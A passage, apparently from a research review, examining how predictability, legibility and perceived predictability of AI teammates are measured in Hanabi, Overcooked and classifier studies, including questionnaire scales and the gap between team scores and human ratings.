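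The experiments fit the last column better. Dragan and Srinivasa tested people with no special experience of robots, using movements by a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a person. The 2013 experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. In the user studies reported in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), exaggerating the robot's movement made it significantly more legible, up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the movement confused people and they became significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent. Their method therefore limits how far a path may depart from the expected one.

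Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, define explicable, legible and predictable behaviour within a single model. In this account, a person has several hypotheses about the agent, including one that it is unlike anything they had considered, and updates the probability of each as the agent acts. Behaviour is explicable if the familiar hypotheses can still account for it, legible if it makes the agent's true goal probable, and predictable if it makes the rest of the agent's behaviour probable. Behaviour that people can't explain is therefore not legible either, however strongly it rules out the other familiar goals.

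Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with an office robot that people think is delivering either coffee or mail. If the robot sets off along a path that is efficient for both, people aren't surprised, but they can't tell which delivery it is making. A path that is efficient only for coffee reveals the goal. Another path is inefficient for both but leaves only one way to continue, so people can foresee every remaining step without knowing what the robot is delivering.

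Unlike the definition in the 2013 work, this definition of predictability doesn't assume that people know the goal. It is closer to what a researcher measures by pausing a game and asking what comes next. People answer by averaging over the goals they still consider possible, so a wrong prediction may mean that they misjudged the goal, or that they knew it but expected the agent to reach it differently. Telling some people the goal before they answer would separate these causes.

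### Prediction during cooperative play

Foreseeing a partner's moves can improve the team's score. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 87 people played Overcooked with two agents in five kitchens. Some players saw a trained program's predictions of the agent's next three actions on the screen. Others saw random predictions or none.

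The trained program's predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens, while random predictions did not. In the fifth kitchen, the players could easily divide the work and rarely got in each other's way, so they had little to gain from knowing where the agent would go next. Because players saw the predictions on the screen, the experiment doesn't show how well people could predict the agents unaided. Wang and colleagues asked players to rate how well they could predict the agent, but never asked them for predictions that could be checked.

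The program correctly predicted 60–87% of the agents' actions in games with people. In every kitchen, it predicted the agent trained with a varied group of partners more accurately than the self-play agent, which also scored lower overall. An agent's predictability depends partly on its partner. The program was less accurate with human partners than with artificial ones in seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, probably because people led the agents into situations that were not in the program's training data.

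*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) records more detailed beliefs from 25 pairs of people working on a task in which one person guides the other in drawing a route on a map. Participants reported what they were doing, what they thought their partner intended and what they saw as the team's goal. The dataset contains 2,987 actions with such reports.

The reports don't directly measure legibility. The options for a partner's intent mostly describe whether the partner has understood, while the options for a person's own reasoning include carrying out a plan and repairing a mistake. To compare one person's belief with the other's actual intention, both questions would need the same options.

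The dataset suggests that knowing what someone is thinking may help only a little in predicting what they do. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 predicted the type of the drawer's next action with 56% accuracy when the guide could see the drawing and 59% when the guide couldn't. Giving the model the beliefs the drawer reported raised these figures to 58% and 61%. Some other models gained more and some gained less, including one that gained nothing in one of the two conditions.

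### When the questions affect the game

People who have to predict an agent's next move may pay more attention to its habits than ordinary players would, and so learn its conventions faster. The questions may also interrupt their planning and make them play worse. In either case, their scores no longer represent normal play.

Chen and colleagues interrupted participants only three times, for about 10–20 seconds each, when the route was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. After the task, participants reviewed screenshots of all their actions and described their thinking in more detail, with their earlier answers as reminders. This method disturbs the task less than asking about every action as it happens, but people may misremember their reasons or invent ones that fit what happened. All the pairs answered questions during the task, so we can't tell from the dataset whether the questions changed how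 they worked.

Later reports are particularly unreliable for predictions, because people who already know the agent's move may believe they expected it. Researchers need to record each prediction before the move. To check whether asking affects play, they can have a second group play the same games without questions and compare the scores. If the scores differ, people watching recorded games can make the predictions instead.

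### Predictable agents that play badly

An agent that always discards its oldest card is easy to predict but useless as a partner. The picture program that kept answering "no" to "Is it raining?" shows the same problem in a real system. People predicted its answers to such questions much better once they noticed this habit, even though it was a fault. A developer who trained an agent only for predictability could reward faults like this.

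Skill can also make an agent harder to predict. A strong Hanabi agent may find a good play that the person overlooks, so the person predicts a weaker move. This failed prediction looks the same as one caused by an unfamiliar convention. Researchers can show the person the move and ask whether they now see why the agent made it. They can also repeat the test with experts. If experts predict the move and beginners don't, skill is a likely explanation, unless the experts have learned different conventions.

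Predictability can't replace the team score. Comparisons of predictability are easiest to interpret when the agents are of similar strength. Limiting the test to positions with several equally good moves also helps, because a strong agent and a weak one then differ mainly in which good move they prefer.

### Programs as stand-ins for human predictors

Programs can easily make thousands of predictions, but they may not predict as people do. A program trained on an agent's past games, like the one in the Overcooked experiment, mainly measures how regular the agent's behavior is. Given enough games, it could perfectly predict a self-play agent that follows private conventions, even if those conventions baffled every human partner.

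Such a program also doesn't show the best that people could achieve. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained one neural network to predict the picture program's successes and failures from the question and the picture. It reached 65% accuracy after about 81,000 examples, while people reached about 76% after 50. Another network, which also had the program's internal probabilities for each answer, reached 81%. They draw no conclusion about whether people or machines are better at this, but the difference between the two networks shows how much a program's result depends on the information it receives.

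Language models might seem closer to people, since they can make predictions without special training. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a language model predict how programs would sort texts into categories. On several datasets, the model was right more than 70% of the time without seeing any examples of the program's choices.

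Half the test texts were ones that the program had sorted incorrectly, so a model that always gave the correct category would have scored 50%. A model that scored 70% must have matched at least 40% of the program's errors. Poché and colleagues suggest that the models mostly solved the sorting task themselves, and that their answers often happened to match the program's. Adding examples or explanations of the program's behaviour changed the predictions only slightly. Telling the models to simulate the program generally made their predictions worse.

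A language model asked to predict a Hanabi agent's moves could take the same shortcut and choose the move it would make itself. It would then seem to understand any agent that plays the way it does. Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases where the program makes errors, because these reveal behaviour specific to the program. The equivalent in Hanabi would be positions where the agent departs from the usual good move.

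Hiding the names of the categories does not fully solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1", the highest-scoring explanation revealed which category each label stood for but gave the model no information about how the program chose.

A language model that predicts an agent accurately may still be a poor guide to what people expect. To be a useful stand-in for newcomers, it should make the same wrong predictions as they do and improve at about the same rate. Researchers can test this by giving people and the model the same positions and feedback, then comparing their learning curves.

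## Questionnaire ratings of predictability and legibility

Researchers can also ask people who have played with an agent how strongly they agree with statements such as "the agent was predictable." This takes little time and doesn't interrupt the game. According to *Four Years in Review* (2020), questionnaires of this kind appeared in more than half of all papers on human-robot interaction between 2016 and 2019. The answers measure perceived predictability, which is how well people feel they can predict the agent. It may be high even if they would predict the agent's moves badly.

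### How researchers build and check a rating scale

A rating scale consists of several statements, called items, about one quality that researchers can't observe directly. People rate their agreement with each item, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their score is usually the average. Researchers start with more items than they need, drop those that experts consider irrelevant or that ordinary readers misunderstand, and then test the rest on a larger group.

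Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to the different items agree. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. When answers to all the items vary by similar amounts, it is approximately

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Six items with an average correlation of 0.80 give an alpha of 0.96. Fourteen items reach 0.93 with an average correlation of only 0.49, so a long scale can look very consistent even if its items are only moderately related.

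Factor analysis identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If answers about predicting an agent form one group and answers about understanding its hints form another, a single average of all the items mixes two different qualities.

A scale can pass both checks and still measure the wrong thing. For example, if people answer every item according to how much they liked the agent, their answers will be consistent and the items will form a single group. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as whether ratings differ between agents that differ in predictability, and whether people who give higher ratings make better predictions. They can also check that the scale doesn't duplicate an existing one.

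A single improvised item, such as "the bot is predictable", allows few of these checks. One player may agree because the bot repeats itself, and another because it makes sensible moves. Researchers have nothing to compare the answer with, so they can't tell how much of it reflects the wording or a careless click. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, point out that such an item may be valid, but there is no evidence of this without testing. In one of their studies, six items had an alpha of 0.874, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.54. Nearly half the variation in a typical item was therefore not shared with the others, which shows how much a single answer can miss.

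### A scale for perceived predictability

Schuff and colleagues started with 60 items. Ratings from six experts and written interviews with 25 online workers helped them reduce the list to 12, and a study with 200 people reduced it to six. During the interviews, some people said they were neutral but chose 5 out of 7, so the researchers labelled every point on the scale in words.

The six items cover three facets of predictability:

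| Facet | What it covers | What people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Being able to predict the system overall | Whether it behaves predictably, and whether they can tell its likely responses |
| Epistemic | Having seen enough of the system | Whether they have observed enough responses, and whether past responses tell them what to expect |
| Aleatory | The system not behaving randomly | Whether they can tell the reasons for its decisions, and whether its behaviour has a consistent pattern |

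The heads-or-tails agents show why the last two facets differ. People have seen plenty of the coin-tosser after 100 rounds, but its moves are still random. The tails agent is perfectly regular, even if people have seen it play only one round.

In the study that produced the final six items, people saw examples of an invented system sorting coloured shapes into classes A and B. They predicted its output for three shapes, then rated it. The study used five versions, which differed in how consistently the system sorted the shapes and how many examples people saw. People rated the most predictable version 2.0 points higher than the most random one. But doubling the number of examples in one version raised the average rating by only 0.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings clearly reflect large differences in randomness, but the evidence that they reflect learning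 is weaker.

Alpha was 0.961 in this study, and scores on the three facets correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.90. Schuff and colleagues conclude that researchers can use one overall average. They keep the facets for cases where scores for experience and randomness should differ, as with the coin-tosser. Alpha is high partly because the researchers used the same 200 people's answers to choose the items and to evaluate them.

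### Explanations, randomness and correct predictions

The other study had 200 new participants and a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up scores for individual words, so it made systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good" as positive. Participants saw 20 reviews with the program's decisions, predicted its decisions on 20 new sentences, and then filled in the questionnaire. The program misclassified half the new sentences, so anyone who only judged whether each sentence was positive would have predicted the non-random version correctly 50% of the time.

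The researchers divided participants into eight groups of 25. Six groups saw the non-random program with no explanation, with a heatmap that highlighted influential words, or with a bar chart of the same information. Two groups saw each of these three versions, and one of the two could also enter its own sentences. The remaining two groups saw, without explanations, a program with medium or high random noise in its word scores.

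The table gives the estimated effects. The effects of explanations are for people who did not try their own sentences. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. The estimates for randomness follow from the published model coefficients.

| Comparison | Change in felt predictability (scale of 1 to 7) | Change in correct predictions |
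|---|---|---|
| Heatmap instead of no explanation | +0.22 (p = 0.06) | +5 percentage points (p = 0.13) |
| Bar chart instead of no explanation | −0.08 (p = 0.44) | +4 percentage points (p = 0.19) |
| Heatmap instead of bar chart | +0.30 (p = 0.01) | about +1 percentage point |
| Medium randomness instead of none | about +0.1 | about −15 percentage points (p < 0.001) |
| High randomness instead of none | about +0.1 | about −17 percentage points (p < 0.001) |

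Schuff and colleagues conclude that explanations changed how predictable the program felt to people, but not how often they predicted it correctly. The clear effect is that people rated the program as more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers can't tell whether heatmaps raised the ratings or bar charts lowered them. The heatmap's advantage seems to disappear among people who tried their own sentences. Explanations may still help people make correct predictions, because the estimated gain of 5 points from heatmaps has a standard error of about 3, so the true gain could be as large as about 11 points.

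People predicted the random versions far less accurately but felt just as able to predict them. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own reading of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the program. With coloured shapes, they had no opinion of their own to rely on. Only two of the example reviews appeared twice, so people also had few chances to notice the program treating the same review differently.

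The finding that randomness left ratings unchanged has a statistical weakness because the model also adjusts for ratings on SIPA, an existing scale of how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems. SIPA and the perceived predictability scale had a correlation of 0.856. Given their alphas of 0.874 and 0.852, measurement error limits the correlation to about √(0.874 × 0.852), or 0.86, so the two scales were almost interchangeable in this study. If randomness lowered both ratings equally, a model that held SIPA constant would show no effect on perceived predictability. Comparing the groups' ratings without this adjustment would avoid the problem.

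The ratings predicted correctness only in a model that adjusted for trust and several other factors. Among otherwise similar people, those who felt more able to predict the program made somewhat better predictions, while those who trusted it more made worse ones. Without these adjustments, the correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, so a researcher could not have used the ratings alone to identify the people who predicted well.

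These systems were classifiers, so they had no partner to respond to and shared no score with the people using them. But the same mistake could easily happen in Hanabi, where players may feel able to predict an agent because they know what they would do in its place.

### Rating Hanabi partners

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two scales for people who work with a partner. The perceived cooperativity scale has 14 items about what the partner can do, such as adapting its communication and reacting to guidance. The teaming perception scale has nine items, three each about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution. Both scales use six-point agreement ratings, and each has a nearly identically worded version for human partners.

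The researchers tested the scales with 409 people in three studies. In one, 182 people checked facts with different versions of a chatbot. In another, 133 electric car drivers rated a route planner, using only the cooperativity scale. The remaining 94, all students, each played six games of Hanabi: two with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with Rainbow, an agent that had learned by playing with Piers. The table shows their average ratings.

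| What people rated | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's behaviour was predictable | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Partner made its aims clear | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Partner could detect difficulties | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Partner was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Cooperativity, average of the original 15 items | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
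| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the person's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Teaming, average of all nine items | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

People rated the human partner slightly but significantly higher than the rule-based agent on cooperativity. They found the two equally predictable and about equally clear about their aims, so predictability does not explain the difference. The human partner's lead was largest in detecting difficulties, and people also rated the human higher for taking the initiative and being open to influence. The two did not differ significantly in overall teaming. The learning agent scored much lower on everything except people's ratings of their own contribution.

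The human partner ranked first and the learning agent last, as the researchers had predicted, and they take this as evidence that the scales work. But the three partners probably differed in skill as well as in conventions, so a scale that measured only skill might have produced the same order. The cooperativity scale's average alpha was 0.93, and it was still 0.91 when drivers rated the route planner, even though a route planner is hardly a teammate. High consistency therefore doesn't show that people were rating cooperation in any strong sense.

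The scales leave out much of what matters for conventions. Only one of the 14 cooperativity items is directly about predicting the partner, and none is about whether a hint meant what the person thought it meant. The item that came closest to covering clashing conventions was about whether the partner could realise that the two players had different approaches. Attig and colleagues dropped it because answers to it fitted poorly with answers to the other items, and because people were less sure how to answer it than they were with any other item. Dropping it was a reasonable way to make the scale more consistent.

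### Fluency items

Many of the questionnaire items that researchers use in games come from work on human-robot teams. *Evaluating fluency in human–robot collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) defines fluency as the coordinated meshing of joint activities in a well-synchronised team. The paper brings together subjective measures based on ratings and objective measures based on the timing of actions, such as how long the person stands idle while the robot works.

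The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) lists eight of the rating items. People rate whether the team worked fluently together, whether the robot contributed to that fluency, and whether the robot was committed to the team's success. They also rate the robot's intelligence, trustworthiness, cooperation and importance to the team, as well as the importance of the human. None of the eight items is about predicting the robot's next action or understanding its intentions.

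The database's reviewers found that the scale met 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. Hoffman had reported a measure of consistency and a test of validity but no factor analysis. Without one, it is unclear whether the eight items should be added into a single score.

People's ratings of fluency may also fail to reflect differences in timing. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* describes an online experiment with videos that varied the timing of human and robot actions. Most of the subjective fluency measures showed no differences. The participants only watched, so they may have cared less about delays than someone waiting for a robot to hand over a part.

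### What else affects a rating

People who have just lost a game may rate everything about their partner lower, including its predictability. Hanabi players see the score throughout, so their ratings can easily reflect the result. Attig and colleagues recommend that future studies compare ratings with performance and errors. Researchers could also compare ratings from games with similar scores, or show observers recordings that stop before the result is clear. People may also have blamed the partner for poor results, since they rated their own contribution about as highly with the learning agent as with any other partner.

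Liking and respect for a partner affect ratings too. In the Hanabi study, cooperativity correlated at 0.84 with perceived competence for the human partner, and at 0.43 to 0.59 with perceived warmth across the three partners. Competent partners are often cooperative, which may explain some of this correlation. But people answered all the questionnaires in the same session, and a general impression or a habit of agreeing can raise every score. All the predictability and cooperativity items have positive wording, so someone who agrees with everything gives any partner a high score. Hoffman's list includes negative items, such as one about the robot being uncooperative, which help reveal this habit. Researchers can also design a scale to measure feelings about a partner separately from coordination, as the *Connection Coordination Rapport CCR Scale* (2025) does for people's rapport with robots.

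Trust ratings can't substitute for ratings of felt predictability. In the review experiment, people who saw heatmaps felt more able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts, but trusted it less. People also don't always want a machine to be predictable. One person whom Schuff and colleagues interviewed said that an AI should be just unpredictable enough to be worth having. Someone who gives a machine a low predictability rating may therefore mean it as praise.

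Beliefs about machines can change ratings even when people don't know who their partner is during the game. After the two games but before the questionnaire, Attig and colleagues told participants whether they had played with a person or an agent, so this information could affect their ratings but not their play. Some of the human partner's 0.4-point lead may come from people giving a person more credit than a program for the same behaviour. Asking half the participants to rate their partner before they find out would show how much of the lead this explains.

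The order of play can affect ratings as well as scores, because people may judge later partners against earlier ones. Attig and colleagues varied the order, but each person played both agents in one session and the human partner in another, so the human partner never came between the two agents. The learning agent may have seemed worse when it came straight after the rule-based one. Researchers know each person's order, so they can compare only the ratings each person gave their first partner, though this leaves less data.

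### Predicting, understanding and working well together

People can rate whether they feel able to predict a partner's next move, whether they understand what its moves are meant to achieve, and whether the team worked well. The second rating corresponds to legibility, but people only report whether they understood, and nobody checks whether they were right.

The agent that gives a rank hint for every purpose could get a 6 out of 6 for predictability and a 2 for the clarity of its intentions. An agent whose hints are varied but easy to understand could get a 2 for predictability and a 6 for clarity. Both average 4, but a developer would need to make the first agent's intentions clearer and the second agent more predictable.

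Averaging more items makes the loss worse. If people's agreement that an agent is predictable falls from 5 to 2 and their other answers stay the same, the average of the 14 cooperativity items falls by only 0.2 points, half the gap between the human partner and the rule-based agent. The teaming average has a similar problem, because people rate their own contribution highly whoever the partner is. The human partner scored about 2 points higher than the learning agent on the items about the team and on those about the partner, but only 1.2 points higher on the average of all nine items.

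The Hanabi ratings show that how predictable people find an agent can differ from their overall impression of it. For the learning agent, the predictability item correlated at only 0.45 with the total of the other items, the lowest of the original 15. Some players must have found the agent fairly predictable but uncooperative, or the reverse. Attig and colleagues recommend looking at individual items for this kind of diagnosis, though a single item is an unreliable measure.

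Even a scale devoted to predictability can mix predictability with understanding. One of Schuff and colleagues' six items is about whether users can tell the reasons for the system's decisions. Someone playing with the agent that always gives rank hints might strongly agree that it has a consistent pattern but strongly disagree that they can tell its reasons. Both items belong to the same facet, so even the facet score would hide the difference.

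## How the ranking changes when people rate the agents

Several experiments, mostly in Hanabi and Overcooked, have collected both scores and ratings for the same agents. Sometimes the same agent ranks first on both measures. In other cases, people clearly prefer one of two agents that score about equally well when playing with people, or they give low ratings to an agent that coordinates well with unfamiliar programs.

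### SmartBot against other-play

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 adults play with an other-play agent and with SmartBot, the rule-based agent with the highest self-play score at the time. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, because it was designed for unfamiliar partners.

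After a practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers balanced the order of the agents. The experiment was single-blind, so participants didn't know which agent they were playing with. They rated 12 statements from 1 to 7 after each game, and at the end they compared the two agents on eight questions.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), though a real difference could have been missed because there were only 87 games with each agent and some decks are much harder than others. But people strongly favoured SmartBot when they compared the two agents directly. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, a better player and better at understanding the game. Only the question about mental workload had no clear winner,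 and comments suggested that other-play was often less work because people had given up on coordinating with it.

Three people each reached 24 points in a game with other-play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 points with other-play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

The experiment provides less evidence about predictability than its labels suggest, because the items labelled "predictability" asked whether an agent was reliable. A partner that always makes the same mistake is predictable but not reliable. The items on understanding are closer to legibility. When people rated each agent after a game, neither trust nor reliability ratings differed significantly between the agents, although people favoured SmartBot on both in the direct comparisons. Comparing two partners side by side may reveal smaller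 differences, but someone who liked SmartBot more could also have favoured it on every question.

Experience with Hanabi made a large difference to the ratings. The 19 people who rated their experience above 5 out of 7 gave SmartBot about the same ratings as the other 10 did, but they rated other-play lower for teamwork, comfort, how well the team played, and how well the person and the agent understood each other. The less experienced players rated the two agents similarly. This comparison counts three ratings from one person as if they came from three people, which overstates the evidence. However, an analysis that allowed for differences between people also found that the gap between the agents depended on experience.

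Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard to do with a partner that plays strangely. This would fit a clash of conventions, since SmartBot uses common human conventions and novices know few of them. But experts are also better at spotting mistakes. Siu and colleagues also cite the finding that experience correlated significantly with score for SmartBot (0.25) and not for other-play (0.19). The difference between these correlations is too small to support any conclusion about the agents.

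### Eight agents and 241 people

In the larger 2025 experiment, Siu and colleagues tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and then four with another, again without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each agent was practice. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score.

Three of the agents used off-belief learning, at levels 1, 2 and 4. Two others were an other-play agent and Any-Play, a reinforcement learning agent whose training rewards diverse ways of playing. SmartBot and the weaker HolmesBot followed hand-written rules, and RandomBot chose random legal moves.

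After each set of games, people rated eight statements from 1 to 7. The researchers added up the scores for six of them to get a teamwork rating. These six covered teamwork, trust, the agent's predictability, whether the person understood the agent's intentions, whether the agent understood theirs, and how well the team would do in future. During play, people could also click a button to mark the agent's last move as "questionable", a word the researchers deliberately left undefined.

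The table lists the agents by their average score with a mixed pool of programs built with other methods. The paper shows the ratings only in a graph, so the last column is based on the paper's description of them.

| Agent | Score with mixed pool | Score with a copy | Teamwork rating from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 16.4 | 23.9 | Low, comparable to SmartBot |
| Any-Play | 16.1 | 23.1 | Low |
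| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 14.8 | 23.4 | Among the highest |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 13.5 | 24.2 | Among the highest |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 12.5 | 21.3 | Among the highest |
| SmartBot | 10.4 | 23.3 | Comparable to other-play |
| HolmesBot | 6.2 | 20.7 | – |
| RandomBot | 1.6 | 1.2 | Lowest |

A developer who chose an agent by its score with unfamiliar programs would pick other-play or Any-Play, but people preferred the off-belief agents and scored higher with them. For these agents, team scores with people agree with the ratings, while scores with other programs are misleading. Off-belief learning also did best with the human proxies in the Hanabi challenge.

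SmartBot and other-play got comparable ratings in 2025. Siu and colleagues say this largely supports the 2021 experiment, but people clearly preferred SmartBot in that one. The participants' experience may explain the difference. In 2021, about two-thirds rated their experience above 5 out of 7, while in 2025 only 93 of the 241 rated theirs 4 or higher. If mainly experienced players object to other-play, a less experienced group should rate the two agents more similarly. The researchers could test this with their existing data by comparing the two agents' ratings separately for novices and experts.

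The experiment asked people about predictability, both after each set of games and in a final comparison of the two agents. But the paper and its appendix report only totals that combine predictability with the other items. These totals can't show whether people found the off-belief agents more predictable, or just trusted them more and expected to do well with them. Publishing each agent's average predictability rating would provide this information without any new games.

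### What goes with a high rating

The researchers correlated the teamwork rating with measures of each agent's play, first for all eight agents and then without RandomBot:

| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Team score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with the mixed pool | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
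| Variety of pairs of a move and the response to it | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| How closely each move depends on the partner's last one | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| How often it plays a card it knows is unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| How often it plays a card it knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Variety here means entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of turns on which the agent makes a particular move. An agent that always discards the card in the same position has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 20 moves equally often has the maximum, about 3.0. Apart from RandomBot, agents with more varied moves tended to get higher ratings. An agent that gives a different hint in each situation may still be easy to predict for someone who can see the situation, so the higher ratings don't mean that people liked unpredictable partners.

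The measure of dependence between moves is how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move. Siu and colleagues expected ratings to peak at a moderate value, so they fitted a curve instead of a straight line. They suggest that Any-Play and HolmesBot, which have the highest values, may depend on short-term coordination that people can't follow. But other-play and the level-4 off-belief agent have similar values (0.36 and 0.33), so this measure can't explain why people rated them so differently.

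The correlations are based on less evidence than their p-values suggest. The 241 people gave 482 ratings, but measures such as self-play score and variety of moves have only one value per agent, no matter how many people rated that agent. For these measures, the experiment effectively has eight data points, or seven without RandomBot.

The published figures give a rough upper limit on how strongly a measure can correlate with the agents' average ratings. A measure with one fixed value per agent can only account for differences between those averages. Without RandomBot, the strongest such measure has a correlation of 0.332 with individual ratings, so differences between agents account for at least 0.332², or 11%, of the variation. Self-play score has a correlation of 0.168 with individual ratings, so its correlation with the seven average ratings is at most 0.168 / 0.332, or 0.51, if each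 agent is weighted by its number of ratings. With seven data points, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Of the measures fitted with a straight line to all seven agents, only the variety of moves could reach this, with a maximum of 0.91.

The team score with people, by contrast, varies between people who play with the same agent. Each person's score is an average of only three games, so luck with the cards weakens its correlation with their rating. If luck accounted for half the variance in these averages, an underlying correlation of 0.29 would appear as about 0.20.

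Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's score with other programs predicts how people rate it better than its score with people does. With RandomBot excluded, the rating's correlation is 0.23 with the agent's score when paired with programs trained by the same method, and 0.20 with its score when paired with people. But the first correlation is based on long-run average scores and covers only the five agents trained by reinforcement learning, while the second is based on noisy individual scores and also includes SmartBot and HolmesBot. A fairer test would use each agent's average score with people and the same set of agents for both correlations.

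### Blunders as a rival explanation

People may dislike an agent for making obvious mistakes, even if its conventions are familiar. Siu and colleagues looked at two kinds of blunder: discarding a card the agent knows is playable and playing one it knows is unplayable. Anyone who understands the rules can recognise both without knowing any conventions.

The button data show that people notice these moves. In 43% of clicks after the agent played a card, the agent had known the card was unplayable. Such moves made up about 1% of most agents' turns in games between programs, so they were heavily over-represented among the clicks. In 13% of clicks after a discard, the agent had known the card was playable.

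That leaves 57% of the clicks after plays and 87% of those after discards. Some of these moves may have followed unfamiliar conventions. Others may have been unlucky moves, subtler mistakes or good moves that the person didn't understand. One participant in 2021 complained that the other-play agent threw away cards after being given information about them. The agent may have blundered or interpreted the hints by a convention that the person didn't share.

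The researchers suggest that known-unplayable plays may help explain why people gave other-play and Any-Play low ratings. In games between programs, both made such plays on 1.2% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for the level-2 and level-4 off-belief agents, which people rated among the highest. If an agent takes about 33 turns per game, the difference is roughly one extra blunder in 15 games, and each participant played only four games with an agent. The researchers also write that every agent except other-play was below 0.5%, but their own table contradicts this. The agents may blunder more often with people than with other programs, but the paper doesn't report those rates.

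The other blunder is discarding known-playable cards. The researchers estimate that doing this on one more turn in a hundred would lower the teamwork rating by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale. But apart from RandomBot, the agents' rates ranged only from about 0% to 0.5%, so this estimate goes well beyond the data. It also comes from comparing agents that differ in many other ways. SmartBot discarded known-playable cards four times as often as other-play (0.4% against 0.1%), yet people preferred it in 2021 and rated it about the same in 2025.

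Blunders therefore probably explain some of the dislike, but the published rates don't explain why people preferred the off-belief agents to other-play. A more direct test would add a filter that replaces only these blunders with reasonable moves. Siu and colleagues suggest such filters as future work. If people rated the filtered version of other-play as highly as the off-belief agents, blunders would be the main problem. If the ratings barely changed, unfamiliar conventions would be a more likely cause.

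### Scores and ratings in Overcooked

Three studies in Overcooked report both scores and people's opinions of the same agents.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games in five kitchens. After every two games, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. The main agent had trained by fictitious co-play, a form of population training like the one in the Hanabi challenge. It scored significantly higher with people than the other agents, and people also preferred it to each of them.

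Further down the ranking, two agents delivered similar numbers of dishes with people, but people significantly preferred one of them. The preferred agent had trained with a clone of human players, and the other had trained in a group of agents that played with one another. Strouse and colleagues point out that human players often stood still, as did the clone, but agents in ordinary training rarely do. An agent that has never met a stationary partner may not know how to get around one, which would frustrate people even if the team eventually delivered as many dishes.

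In kitchens with two cooking pots, people and the fictitious co-play agent used both pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The difference between the two pots' shares of use was 0.14 for people and 0.11 for the fictitious co-play agent. So the agent with the highest score and the most support from people also came closest to the human habit. But using both pots equally often doesn't show that an agent chooses the pot its partner expects at a given moment.

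In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues found a clearer disagreement between scores and ratings. Eighty people played in one of two kitchens and rated each agent on seven qualities, including consistency, human-likeness and how well it adapted to them. E3T scored highest. It trains with a partner whose moves are partly random and learns to predict what its partner will do. But people gave higher average ratings to two agents that had trained in a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens. One of these had never seen the test kitchens. The other had some extra practice in them and was rated significantly higher than E3T.

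The agent without extra practice had the fewest collisions with people, who rated it the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating. Jha and colleagues suggest that it tends to get out of people's way and adapt to their plans, which can lower the score when those plans are poor. This could plausibly explain the different rankings, but they didn't test it by changing only how readily an agent gave way.

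Scores and ratings also agreed in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six agents with 73 people. The new agent, trained in many kitchens and alongside many partners, scored significantly higher than the other five. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. The researchers don't claim a similar lead for consistency or human-likeness. The study didn't include E3T, so it doesn't show whether the new agent would beat E3T on both score and ratings.

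| Study | People | Best agent by score with people | Best agent by ratings or preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Fictitious co-play | Fictitious co-play |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | E3T | The two agents trained in many kitchens |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Many kitchens and partners | Many kitchens and partners, on three of seven qualities |

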